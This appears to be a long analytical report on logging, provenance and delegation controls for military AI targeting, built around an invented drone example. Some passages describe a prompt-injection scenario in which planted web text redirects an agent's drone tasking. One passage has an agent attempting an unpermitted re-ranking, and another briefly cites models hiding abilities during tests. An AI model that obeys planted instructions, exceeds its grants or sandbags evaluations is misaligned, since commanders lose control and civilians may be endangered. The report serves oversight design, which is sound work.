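A forger with access to the whole file could recompute all those hashes in a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The chain is therefore useful only if someone else already holds a later hash. In the invented example, the drone signs its latest hash and sends it to the ground every minute. The forger would also have to change the copies on the ground to escape detection. Those copies also show whether someone has cut records off the end, since a shortened chain is otherwise valid.

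To check a single record in a chain, an investigator needs every record between two of the hashes held on the ground. That could mean 1,800 records, or 3.6 megabytes (MB), and the investigator may not have clearance to read the other records.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four records *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

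root = H(H(H(*a*), H(*b*)), H(H(*c*), H(*d*)))

To prove that *c* is in the tree, whoever holds the log supplies *c*, the hash of *d*, and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The investigator hashes *c*, combines the result with the other two hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root, without seeing any other record. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. The flight has 864,000 records, which is between 2^19 (524,288) and 2^20 (1,048,576), so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

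The two methods work well together. The drone can keep a chain in flight. After landing, the ground crew can check the chain against the hashes they received and then build the tree.

Neither method can show that the system recorded every event. If the detector froze for a minute and wrote nothing, or if its supplier programmed it to skip awkward frames, the chain and the tree would still be intact. Like any hash, they protect false entries as well as true ones. Finding missing events requires comparing the log with another source, such as the camera's frame counter, as completeness tests do.

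### A published design for audit trails

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combines several of these pieces in a design for civilian organisations. The paper starts from the problem that, after something goes wrong, a bank or hospital often can't establish which model version was live or who approved it, because the evidence is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

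The design has three layers. In the first, small programs called emitters report events from training, deployment and daily use. The second stores the events in an append-only hash chain. Auditors use the third to check the chain, filter it by model or date, and export the part they need.

Its best feature is that human decisions go into the same log as technical events. A manager who approves a model, or waives a check, has to enter a name, a reason, the scope of the decision and any conditions. In the invented chain, such an entry could show who accepted a pass mark of 0.80 and on what evidence. (The paper calls one kind of entry an attestation, but means a person's statement, for example about licensing, and not a report signed by a chip.)

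Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library that implements part of the design. It records training runs, datasets and requests to a running model, and a checking function replays the chain of records and reports the first one that doesn't match. For requests it stores hashes, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. If someone later produces a text, the hash can confirm that it matches the original, but no one can recover the text from the hash, so the lorry's summary would be lost unless another log held it.

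The paper includes little testing. The library comes with a sample log, and the researchers work through two imagined cases, a mortgage chatbot that gives unsuitable advice and a hospital assistant whose notes may have led to delayed follow-up. They describe the overhead as modest because a programmer has to add only a few lines of code, but they did not measure any delay the library adds. They leave testing the records with auditors to future work.

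A military builder would need to change several things. The common set of fields has places for the model, dataset and deployment, but not for the records that an output came from, so it can't link the nomination to the three boxes without an extra field. The library's chain starts from a fixed value and has no signatures, so anyone able to edit the file can rebuild it. Replaying a chain reveals whether someone has shortened it only if a later hash exists elsewhere, so Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying reveals shortening needs that qualification. They suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection, and military logs should have both. The library also leaves confidentiality to the user.

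### What to send, keep and delete after one flight

Suppose the invented drone flies for eight hours. Its camera records 864,000 frames, and a 2 kB trace record for each frame adds up to 1.7 gigabytes (GB). The video, at 5 megabits a second, takes up 18 GB. In that time, a radio link of 100 kilobits a second can carry 360 MB, which is 2% of the video or about a fifth of the records.

The drone therefore can't send every record, but most of the records are for frames the software skipped. Only 57,600 frames reach the detector, and their records total 115 MB, a third of the link's capacity.

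Compressing the video also alters the picture slightly, which may be enough to move a score from 0.79 to 0.81, so a rerun needs the exact pixels that the detector received. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 640 pixels takes up 1.2 MB. The table assumes that one in ten of the frames reaching the detector contains a box, and that the drone keeps the exact pixels only for those frames.

| Item (invented example) | Size for the flight | What to do with it |
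|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of the chain, once a minute | 0.1 MB | Send at once |
| Records of tracks, matches and nominations | Under 1 MB | Send at once |
| Records of the frames the detector processed | 115 MB | Send as capacity allows |
| Records of skipped frames | 1.6 GB | Keep aboard until landing |
| Exact pixels of frames with a box | 7.1 GB | Keep aboard; send those behind a nomination |
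| Video | 18 GB | Keep aboard until landing |

The recorded data totals about 27 GB, so a 128 GB memory card could hold four such flights. Memory cards are cheap, so there is no reason to delete data during a flight.

The link also has to carry flight commands and the nominations. If jamming cut its capacity to a quarter, or 90 MB, the 115 MB of detector records would no longer fit. The drone could then send only the records of frames that contained a box, which total 12 MB.

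If the enemy shoots the drone down, the scores for all six of the lorry's sightings, including the three that fell short, are still on the ground, along with the settings and the chip's serial number. Any records the drone had not yet sent are lost. The other 84 frames from those three seconds are lost too, so nobody can check them for a red crescent on the side of the lorry. The hashes received from the drone can confirm a picture but not recreate one, and nobody can rerun the detector without the exact pixels. Sending all six frames takes ten minutes at the link's full speed, so the drone should start as soon as the tracker's result goes to the ground.

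After landing, the crew copies everything on the card to ground storage and checks the copy before wiping the card. A fleet of 100 drones, each making 300 flights a year, would produce 540 terabytes of video annually, so an office might reasonably delete footage after a few months if it led to no nomination. It should first check whether anyone has attacked a place in that footage or reported harm there, since reports of harm can arrive late.

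### Captured drones and classified networks

Detailed logs are a risk if an enemy obtains them, because the list of rejected sightings and their scores would show how to hide lorries. Encryption can largely remove this risk. The drone encrypts each record with a public key, and the matching private key stays on the ground, so the drone cannot decrypt the records it has written.

Whoever captures the drone may also find the secret key it uses to authenticate records. The drone can limit the damage by changing that key every minute and erasing the old one:

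k(i+1) = H(k(i))

Nobody can reverse a hash, so someone who extracts the key at noon could forge records from noon onwards, but not earlier ones. The unit should withdraw the key when it loses contact and distrust anything that arrives later. But whoever holds the first key, k(0), can compute all the others and forge the records of the entire flight, so an office outside the unit should hold it.

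An enemy who captures the drone also gets the detector, and can test it on pictures of lorries for as long as they like. An encrypted log adds little risk by comparison. A central store on the ground is a better target because it holds every drone's records. If it gave every user access to everything, as the Army prototype did, it could do more harm than the missing log.

The drone's records and the target database may be on networks with different classification levels. Information can usually move up to a more secret network fairly easily, but anything moving down needs inspection. The complete trace can therefore exist only on the most highly classified network in the chain, so records from the others should be copied to it automatically.

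A maintainer on a lower network can still receive part of the trace. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for companies that won't share their raw logs, and the same method works here. A pointer gives the record's location and number, with a few non-sensitive fields such as a hash. The maintainer learns that a record exists and can ask someone with clearance to look at it. If an official releases one record, a Merkle proof confirms that it belongs to the log without exposing the rest. Pointers reveal how many nominations a unit made and when, so the higher network might send them in daily batches.

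### Whether logging slows the system down

The other common objection is speed. The invented drone produces 60 kB of records a second, and even a small processor can hash around 100 MB a second, so hashing them takes less than a thousandth of the processor's time. Hashing the exact pixels of two frames a second takes about 2.5%. Hashing every full high-definition frame before compression would mean processing about 187 MB a second, which is too much, but the drone can hash the compressed video instead.

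These are estimates, so a buyer should compare the time per frame on the drone's own computer with logging on and off. The slowest frames matter more than the average, because delays usually come from a program waiting for the memory card.

The detector can hand its record to a separate program and move on to the next frame without waiting for the record to be stored, but a crash could then lose the last second or so of records. Nominations are rare enough that the system can store each record before sending the nomination.

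Designers also have to decide what happens when logging fails altogether. American Patriot batteries went without data recorders in 1991 because of a reasonable fear that the recorders would shut them down. A missile defence system should keep working and warn its crew that it has stopped recording. Target nomination is seldom as urgent, so the system should hold the nomination until logging works again, or require a named commander to release it without a record.

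### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Pentagon's security rules require keeping an application's audit trail for at least one year, or five if the application contains intelligence on sources and methods, according to STIG Viewer's *The ISSO must ensure application audit trails are retained* (2025). For civilian agencies, Vought requires logs to be immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

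Both rules exist mainly to help catch intruders, and the retention periods they set are too short for inquiries into the use of force. In the Minab case, an analyst reportedly flagged the school in 2019, and the strike came in 2026. If a log of who had read that note at the time had been kept for five years, it would have been deleted before an inquiry into the strike could use it.

Keeping everything has also failed. Vought's memo replaced a 2021 memo that required agencies to store vast quantities of logs, which most agencies found neither workable nor worth the cost. In August 2026, CISA followed with guidance for agencies to consider whether they could reconstruct an attack from their logs, as Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports. Militaries can use the same test to decide what to keep. The 115 MB of detector records from a flight are more useful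 to an investigator than most of its 18 GB of video, and cost far less to store for decades.

The unit that flew the drone needs a working copy of the log but shouldn't have the only one, because an inquiry may concern the unit itself. A supplier has the same conflict of interest and needs only the records of its own component, with locations removed where possible. A second full copy should go to an office outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general's, which can also hold k(0) and the hashes that arrive during each flight. The hashes have to reach that office within minutes, because a unit that forwards them at the end of the week has until then to rewrite the log.

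Reading or deleting a trace record should itself create a record. At the highest level of Vought's scale for rating agencies, staff get access to logs only when they need it, and deletion requires two approvals. For trace records, one of those approvals should come from the outside office, which can refuse it while an inquiry is open.

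## Tracking authority when software agents pass on tasks

Each trace record for the lorry has a single authority field, which is enough because the invented chain always runs through the same parts in the same order. An AI agent doesn't follow a fixed order. It is a model that works through a task in steps and chooses at each step whether to call a tool, such as a database search, or give part of the work to another model. (This is narrower than PROV's use of "agent".)

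An agent's delegation chain forms during the task, so engineers can list the tools and models the agent could reach, but not the ones it will use. In the NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, but they do not answer the question.

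The chain can also branch. If each agent may delegate to three others, one request can involve 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents after three rounds.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that delegating a task also transfers authority and responsibility, and that most current systems ignore this. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. A model usually complies with any request that its safety training and instructions don't forbid. In a long chain of agents, a small misunderstanding by the first can therefore reach the last without any of them questioning it.

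### The Pentagon's plans for agents

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A second project covers agents for office work.

Some military software already divides tasks this way. Anduril's Lattice turns one operator's intent into tasks for a team of uncrewed vehicles, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I*. Lattice works with the company's Fury combat aircraft, which went into production in March. The operator supervises and can intervene, but the software assigns each vehicle its tasks.

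The June memorandum on faster AI adoption also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and Blycha, Myint and colleagues, in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), found no public evidence by November of whether the Pentagon had met it.

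### Grants that can only narrow

A grant is a signed permission to carry out a task. It states who gave it, who received it, its purpose, its limits and when it expires. An agent that passes on part of the task issues a new grant, which may be narrower than the agent's own grant but not broader.

If P(g) is the set of actions that grant g permits, a further grant c issued under a parent grant p is valid only when

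P(c) ⊆ P(p)

and c expires no later than p. If every grant follows this rule, no agent can hold a permission that the person at the start didn't give. A service that receives a request should check it against every grant in the chain, because an agent might issue one that is too wide.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the same rule to a branching graph of agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require services to validate the whole delegation chain. It also recommends time limits and lets an organisation cap the chain's length.

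In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A separate record names her as the agent's owner, so it remains clear who is accountable for the agent.

The narrowing rule does not limit totals. If Alice's agent gave two other agents permission to trade $50,000 each, neither grant would be wider than the original, but the two agents together could trade $100,000. A shared counter would prevent this, but every service that accepts the grants would have to check it.

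Typing limits into an agent's instructions is a weak safeguard. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) point out that the instructions can fail and that outside services never see them. They propose a credential that lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a service can enforce. The person should see the translated rules before signing, since "look into this site" could become permission to redirect a drone.

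### What OAuth can record

OAuth is a standard that lets people give an app permission to, for example, read their calendar. If the person agrees, an authorisation server gives the app a token, which is data that proves its permission. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one app to one service. Both assumptions are often false for agents.

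*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines an extension that lets a program exchange one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates the analyst looks like the analyst to the service it calls. Under delegation, the token names both the analyst and the program.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a "site agent" replaces the fixed summary service and asks an "imagery agent" for a new picture. The imagery agent sends the authorisation server the token it received from the site agent, along with a token proving its own identity. The server could return this, slightly simplified:

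```
{
  "sub": "analyst-7",
  "aud": "drone-tasking",
  "scope": "image:request",
  "exp": "14:16",
  "act": {
    "sub": "imagery-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "site-agent" }
  }
}
```

The "sub" line at the top identifies the analyst on whose behalf the programs act. The outer "act" claim names the program now acting, and the inner one names the program before it. An investigator can read the claims from the inside out to see the order in which the programs acted.

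RFC 8693 is a good start but leaves several gaps. The second identity token is optional, so a server can issue a token that names only the analyst. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, so new tokens should expire quickly. The token in one of the standard's examples lasts a minute.

In the May version of their proposal, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) noted that the inner "act" claims are also "informational only". A service isn't meant to base its decision on them, and the standard doesn't prevent a server from dropping them. The proposal defines six ways to preserve the chain, some of which disclose only part of it to the receiving service. Partial disclosure would suit classified networks, where even the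 name of an earlier agent may be secret, provided that someone with clearance can recover the full chain.

The June version expires on 17 December 2026 unless someone renews it. A separate draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), deals with agents that act for people across organisational boundaries. Neither is a finished standard, so a buyer who wants a complete chain has to specify its format in the contract.

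NIST's work is also at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that Booth and colleagues' paper drew over 600 formal responses. By November NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of them, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed a project description as a later step. The project will start with agents inside one organisation and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it may offer little help with an ally's agents.

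### A request that the grant does not cover

At 14:06, three minutes after the lorry appears, the analyst asks the site agent for a summary of the depot. The table shows the two grants that follow.

| Field (invented example) | Grant 1 | Grant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From | Analyst | Site agent |
| To | Site agent | Imagery agent |
| Task | Summarise the depot site | Obtain a new picture of the depot |
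| Permitted actions | Read the target database and target list; request up to two pictures within 2 km | Request one picture within 500 metres |
| Passing on | Imagery work only, once | Not permitted |
| Expires | 14:36 | 14:16 |
| Parent grant | The analyst's own role | Grant 1, by its hash |

The site agent reads the database entry, finds that the last observation is seven years old, and decides it needs a new picture, so it issues grant 2. The imagery agent sends its request to the service that directs the drone. That service checks each grant's signature and expiry time, and whether the grant permits the request. Both grants pass, so the drone turns towards the depot. Software has now chosen where to fly the camera, which a person used to do.

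The picture shows four lorries in the yard. The site agent sends the target-list service a request to move the depot from 31st place to fourth. Grant 1 lets the site agent read the list but not reorder it, so the service rejects the request and writes a trace record of the request, the missing permission, both agents' names and the picture the site agent had just received. That record is as important as the detector's rejected sightings, because it is the only evidence that software tried to change a target's priority.

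The analyst can't solve the problem with a wider grant, because analysts in this unit have no authority to re-rank targets. The officer in charge of the list has to make the change or sign a new grant.

After the refusal, the site agent can still write "four military trucks at a known depot, recommend higher priority" in its summary, because Grant 1 permits it. The officer may well follow that advice. Grants control what software can do directly, but not how it influences people.

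### Four ways the record can mislead

A service account is a login for a program instead of a person. If every agent in a unit uses the same one, the logs record one name for all of them. *AI Identity* describes how this happens when developers apply ordinary OAuth to agents. They often end up replaying the user's own token or issuing one broad key that never changes, and both make it hard to tell who did what.

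A grant can also be too broad to limit an agent to its task. This can easily happen with OAuth, because a token applies every permission it contains at every service it names. Suppose the site agent needs to read the target list and write requests to the drone service. A single token with "read" and "write" for both services would also let it write to the target list, so the re-ranking request would succeed. Using one token to read the target list and another to write to the drone service avoids this.

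Instructions hidden in data are harder to prevent. An enemy might plant a web page saying that any summary of the site should also request pictures of a village 1.5 km away. A language model can't reliably tell such text from its real instructions. The grant would stop a change to the target list, but it would permit the pictures because the village is within 2 km. Signing the sources doesn't solve this either. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment in which software that presented every registered source as authoritative was more exposed to planted instructions than ordinary retrieval. Adding an integrity check fixed the affected cases.

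Finally, a person may approve a plan without seeing its steps. For example, they may approve "Update the site assessment" before the agent works out that this involves redirecting a drone. Each approval should therefore include a hash of the exact text shown to the approver, and any step that text doesn't cover should need a new approval.

| Failure | Sign in the record | Innocent explanation to rule out |
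|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Unrelated tasks under one name, with no person or agent identified | A scheduled job that serves the whole unit |
| Grant too broad | Permissions that no agent ever uses, and no refusals for weeks | A permission kept for rare emergencies |
| Instruction hidden in data | A request unrelated to the task, soon after the agent read a particular item | The model's own mistake |
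| Steps the approver did not see | Steps created after the approval, or outside the approved text | A plan that deliberately left the details open |

To distinguish a planted instruction from a model's mistake, investigators need the text the agent read, in the order it read it. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could log their intent. Such an entry may help an investigator, but the model generates it, just like the rest of its output. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models concealed their abilities during tests, so investigators need to check an agent's stated reason against its actions.

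### Permission and command responsibility

International law can hold commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to act. A program is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, so after an unlawful strike an inquiry would probably focus on what the commander authorised and understood. Grants are good evidence of what the commander authorised, but they don't show that the commander realised "request pictures within 2 km" could send a drone over a village. Like audit trails, they therefore don't satisfy the tracing condition.

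An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". A signature under those conditions is weak evidence that the commander understood what they were authorising. Evidence from before the operation would be better, such as an exercise in which the commander saw what agents did with the same grant of authority.

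Permissions also change during an operation. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that testers do not yet measure "permission state over time" as standard. It argues that commanders need a rule for restoring authority as well as for withdrawing it. If jamming causes a unit to suspend the imagery agent, the agent shouldn't regain its permissions merely because the signal returns. The record should show who restored them and on what evidence, and it should let an investigator work out what each agent was permitted to do at any given second.

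### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture under time pressure

Blycha and colleagues propose the most demanding version of these ideas, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would register every AI system under an identified legal person and attach contract-like documents to the system, written partly in ordinary language and partly in code. Before each action, a component called the legal interlock checks these documents, then allows the action, denies it, refers it to a central service or escalates it to a human. If the human approves, the interlock carries out exactly the action described.

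For military systems, the documents would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. Some kinds of attack could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer. Blycha and colleagues compare this with a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's before mobilising fifty or more armoured troops, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire.

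The automated check should be fast enough. An ordinary processor can verify thousands of signatures a second, so checking a chain of five grants takes at most a few milliseconds. Checking simple rules about area, time or type of target adds almost no delay. Checking rules that need a language model to interpret them, such as whether an action fits the commander's intent, could take seconds and give the wrong answer. Blycha and colleagues haven't yet published measurements of the delay.

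Communications are a harder problem. In the fictional search-and-rescue exercise, a drone carries four of the plan's six coded clauses on a dedicated chip, so it can check its own manoeuvres without a link. If someone cancels the mission while the link is down, the drone continues until the link returns or its authority reaches a preset limit. The commander therefore has to choose how long a cancelled mission may continue. A 15-minute grant would stop the lorry drone soon after jamming began, while a three-hour grant might let it carry on for nearly three hours after a cancellation.

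Human approval takes the most time. At ninety seconds per target, the figure from The Cove, one officer would need at least 25 hours to review the 1,000 or more targets reported for the first day of the Iran campaign. Requiring a legal officer's approval as well would double the work. Several teams could share it, but each target would still get only ninety seconds. If commanders made an emergency exception, like the one for beacon fires in Qin, they might come to use it for most targets.

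Under the proposal, people make most decisions in advance, when they write the rules, and the system escalates only cases that the rules don't settle. If escalations come too fast, the system narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing is sensible for target nomination, where delay is usually safer than error. But if the first approver is already overloaded, adding a second could result in two hasty approvals.

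A nomination can also satisfy rules written in advance when the facts behind it are wrong. If the mission plan permits nominating military vehicles at listed depots, the interlock allows the lorry's nomination within milliseconds, even though the building is now a clinic. A rule that escalates nominations that rely on old observations would catch this case, but only if someone thought to write it.

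The architecture can therefore probably establish at the moment of action that someone gave permission, but it can't ensure that anyone exercised judgement at that moment. Blycha and colleagues accept much of this, leaving the quality of a person's evaluation outside the design and judgements about distinguishing civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm to the commander and legal officer. They also concede that their claims to prevent certain failures still need a formal specification, and that an agent created outside the participating software would hold no valid grant. Systems that check grants would refuse such an agent, but others might not.

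Simulations of the design are under way but have no results yet. Blycha and colleagues invite governments and companies to confidential talks about using it, so they have an interest in its adoption. A military could adopt narrowing grants, short expiry times and records of refusals now, without the registry or the legal documents. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, argues for human influence throughout a decision instead of at a single approval point. For the depot, one person would set the rule on old entries before the mission, and another would look at the new picture during it.

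## Showing the chain to the operator in time to act

A trace helps an operator only if the right part of it reaches them while they can still stop the nomination. The hypothetical drone writes 864,000 records in one flight, and the analyst's screen has room for a few lines. Which lines to show depends on how many minutes the analyst has and how people respond to such information.

### The time budget

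Suppose 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, have 1,000 nominations to review in a day. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per nomination if they do nothing else. If meals, handovers and calls to other offices take a third of each shift, 9.6 minutes remain. If two people also have to review every nomination, each gets 4.8 minutes.

Nominations also arrive unevenly. If ten of the reviewers work by day and 300 nominations arrive in their first four hours, each reviewer has eight minutes per nomination, even without breaks.

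The US military's figures for the Iran campaign allow a comparison with real strike rates. Defense One (2026), drawing on fact sheets and statements from US military units, reported more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days, and the 6 April edition gives over 13,000.

Maven itself has a much higher reported capacity of about 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000 before it included language models. GZERO Media (2026) attributes these figures to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme. *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, published by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, traces them to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson cites in a book excerpt in WIRED. Hvylya describes the targets as hit, while GZERO describes them as processed.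 GZERO's version is more plausible, because CENTCOM's totals are far below 5,000 strikes a day.

| Reported rate | Where the figure comes from | Minutes per target for the same 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 struck on the first day | US military units, via Defense One | Under 14.4 |
| About 460 struck a day over 13 days | CENTCOM | 31 |
| About 340 struck a day over 38 days | CENTCOM | 42 |
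| 5,000 processed a day | Agency officials, via Manson's book | 2.9 |

The rate of strikes doesn't show how quickly people reviewed the targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the first day followed "months and in some cases years" of planning, according to Sentinel Assam's *US strikes 1000 Iran targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Reviewers may therefore have had plenty of time to check many of the first day's targets, although an early review can become outdated, as it did at Minab. Time pressure was probably greatest for targets that analysts found during the campaign, and nobody has published how many such targets there were or how many people reviewed them.

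Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The same testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), also says that synchronising targeting in the region takes hours, down from weeks. The two figures presumably cover different steps, but Stanley didn't define either. If the step that takes seconds includes a person's review, that person has no time to check anything.

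Reviewers can spend more time on some nominations than on others. If 800 of the 1,000 take six minutes each, the other 200 can have 48 minutes each. But the nominations have to be sorted first, and if software does this, it becomes another part of the delegation chain. A lorry at a "known depot" would probably be given six minutes.

### Choosing four facts from the trace

An item belongs on the main screen if a different value would change what the analyst does before the deadline. The age of the evidence belongs there because an analyst who sees that a building was last observed seven years ago can ask for a new picture. The detector's version number can be left off, since the analyst can't do anything with it.

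The operator should see the age of the oldest fact the nomination depends on, with the fact named beside it. "Seven years" alone could be the age of the information about the lorry or the building, and only one of those would be a problem.

The number of independent sources is harder to get right. A House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In the invented example, the depot entry is wrong, but it might still meet that requirement because a human analyst wrote it from a satellite image. The display should therefore show how many separate observations support each fact, and their dates. For the depot, it would show one observation, even though two reports mention it.

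Analysts also need to know when part of the chain is degraded or has changed, such as when a data feed is lost, a self-test fails or a new model is installed. The screen should show only changes that could affect the nomination on it, because analysts who are notified of every software update in the fleet will soon stop reading the notices.

The hardest thing to show the operator is a check that nobody asked the system to run, because a log records only what happened. The unit has to list the expected checks in advance so that software can compare the list with the trace and mark any check that has no record as "not done". If the list omits a check, such as a search of other databases for the same location, the screen won't show that it was missed.

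### A display for the lorry

In the invented example, the analyst's main screen could have these four lines beside the picture.

| Line on the screen (invented example) | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| Lorry: seen 3 minutes ago by one drone; 3 of 6 sightings passed | Watch the six frames |
| Depot: last seen 7 years ago, in one satellite image | Request a new picture |
| Changed: summary model replaced yesterday | Read the database entry itself |
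| Not done: search of other databases, check for people nearby | Start the search, look at the wider footage |

Three equal-sized buttons below them let the reviewer nominate, reject or hold. If holding a nomination requires a form and approving it requires one click, tired reviewers will approve. If time runs out, the nomination should go on hold.

The analyst does not see hashes, firmware versions or trace identifiers, which are kept for the maintainer and the investigator. The analyst also does not see the misleading average score of 0.82 or any overall trust score. An overall score would have to combine three-minute-old information about a lorry with seven-year-old information about a depot, and the analyst could do nothing with the result.

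A display can show more detail when the operator clicks for it. In one that HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe for guarding a military camp, an officer sees a pop-up for each moving object, clicks on it for the threat analysis and its explanation, and can then watch live close-ups from a separate camera. The live close-ups are the most useful layer because they give the officer information that the original classification didn't use.

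An analyst cannot tell from four lines that the drone is running a faulty build of the detector, so this design relies on the start-up test to block such a drone's nominations before they reach the screen.

*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) proposes standardising what operators do with AI outputs. For example, a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would need human review, and a low one would need more intelligence. This makes sense because NATO members apply different confidence thresholds and may interpret the same data differently. But the result depends on which fact the confidence refers to. A detector can identify the lorry with near certainty and provide no information about the depot, so the level of review should depend on the least-supported fact in the nomination.

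Kreps also suggests giving several units identical inputs in an exercise and comparing their responses, which would be a good test of the display. If half the units nominate the lorry and half hold it, they are interpreting the four lines differently.

### Experiments on showing people more

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the experiment, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then saw advice from a human analyst and others saw advice from an AI, after which they could change their answer.

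People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the best informed. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also mattered. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the effect may differ in size among trained analysts. The study also compared people who knew different amounts about AI and didn't train anyone, but the results are a reason to test whether a short AI course makes analysts more careful or only more trusting.

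Confidence scores have had mixed results. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested 72 people who predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Seeing the model's confidence helped participants judge when to follow the model but didn't make their final predictions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people can correct a model only if they have information the model lacks. For the lorry, a new picture of the depot would therefore help more than a better-calibrated score.

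Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this effect when people did tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, gives the clearest example of harm from showing people how a model works. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who could see how the model calculated its answer were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only the answer, apparently because they had too much to look at. A screen showing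 the whole delegation chain could have the same effect.

Explanations do help when they make checking easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI across five studies. They followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking the answer much quicker than solving the maze. The six frames of the lorry are this kind of explanation, because an analyst can watch them in seconds. A heatmap may not be, because the analyst first has to work out what the colours mean.

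Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that required some effort, such as giving an answer first, reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. People liked those designs least, so a buyer who chooses a display from user ratings may reject the safer one. The analyst in the example could be asked to describe the vehicle before the label "military truck" appears, which might take 20 seconds.

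There is less evidence on provenance displays, and the most relevant experiment concerns social media. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the US and Britain images and videos with details of their origin and editing. This often led people to doubt deceptive media, as intended, but when the provenance was incomplete or invalid, some also disbelieved honest media. That could be dangerous in targeting, where an analyst might dismiss the only recent picture of the clinic because its signature was broken, and trust the old depot entry because its records were in order. An analyst who sees "Signature missing" should therefore find out why, and not treat it as evidence that the picture is false.

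*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference overall. Adding a human reviewer, or more information to the reviewer's screen, should therefore be tested with the actual analysts, at the actual pace, using nominations that contain known errors.

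### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In both cases the system had classified an aircraft, or a false track near one, as an incoming missile.

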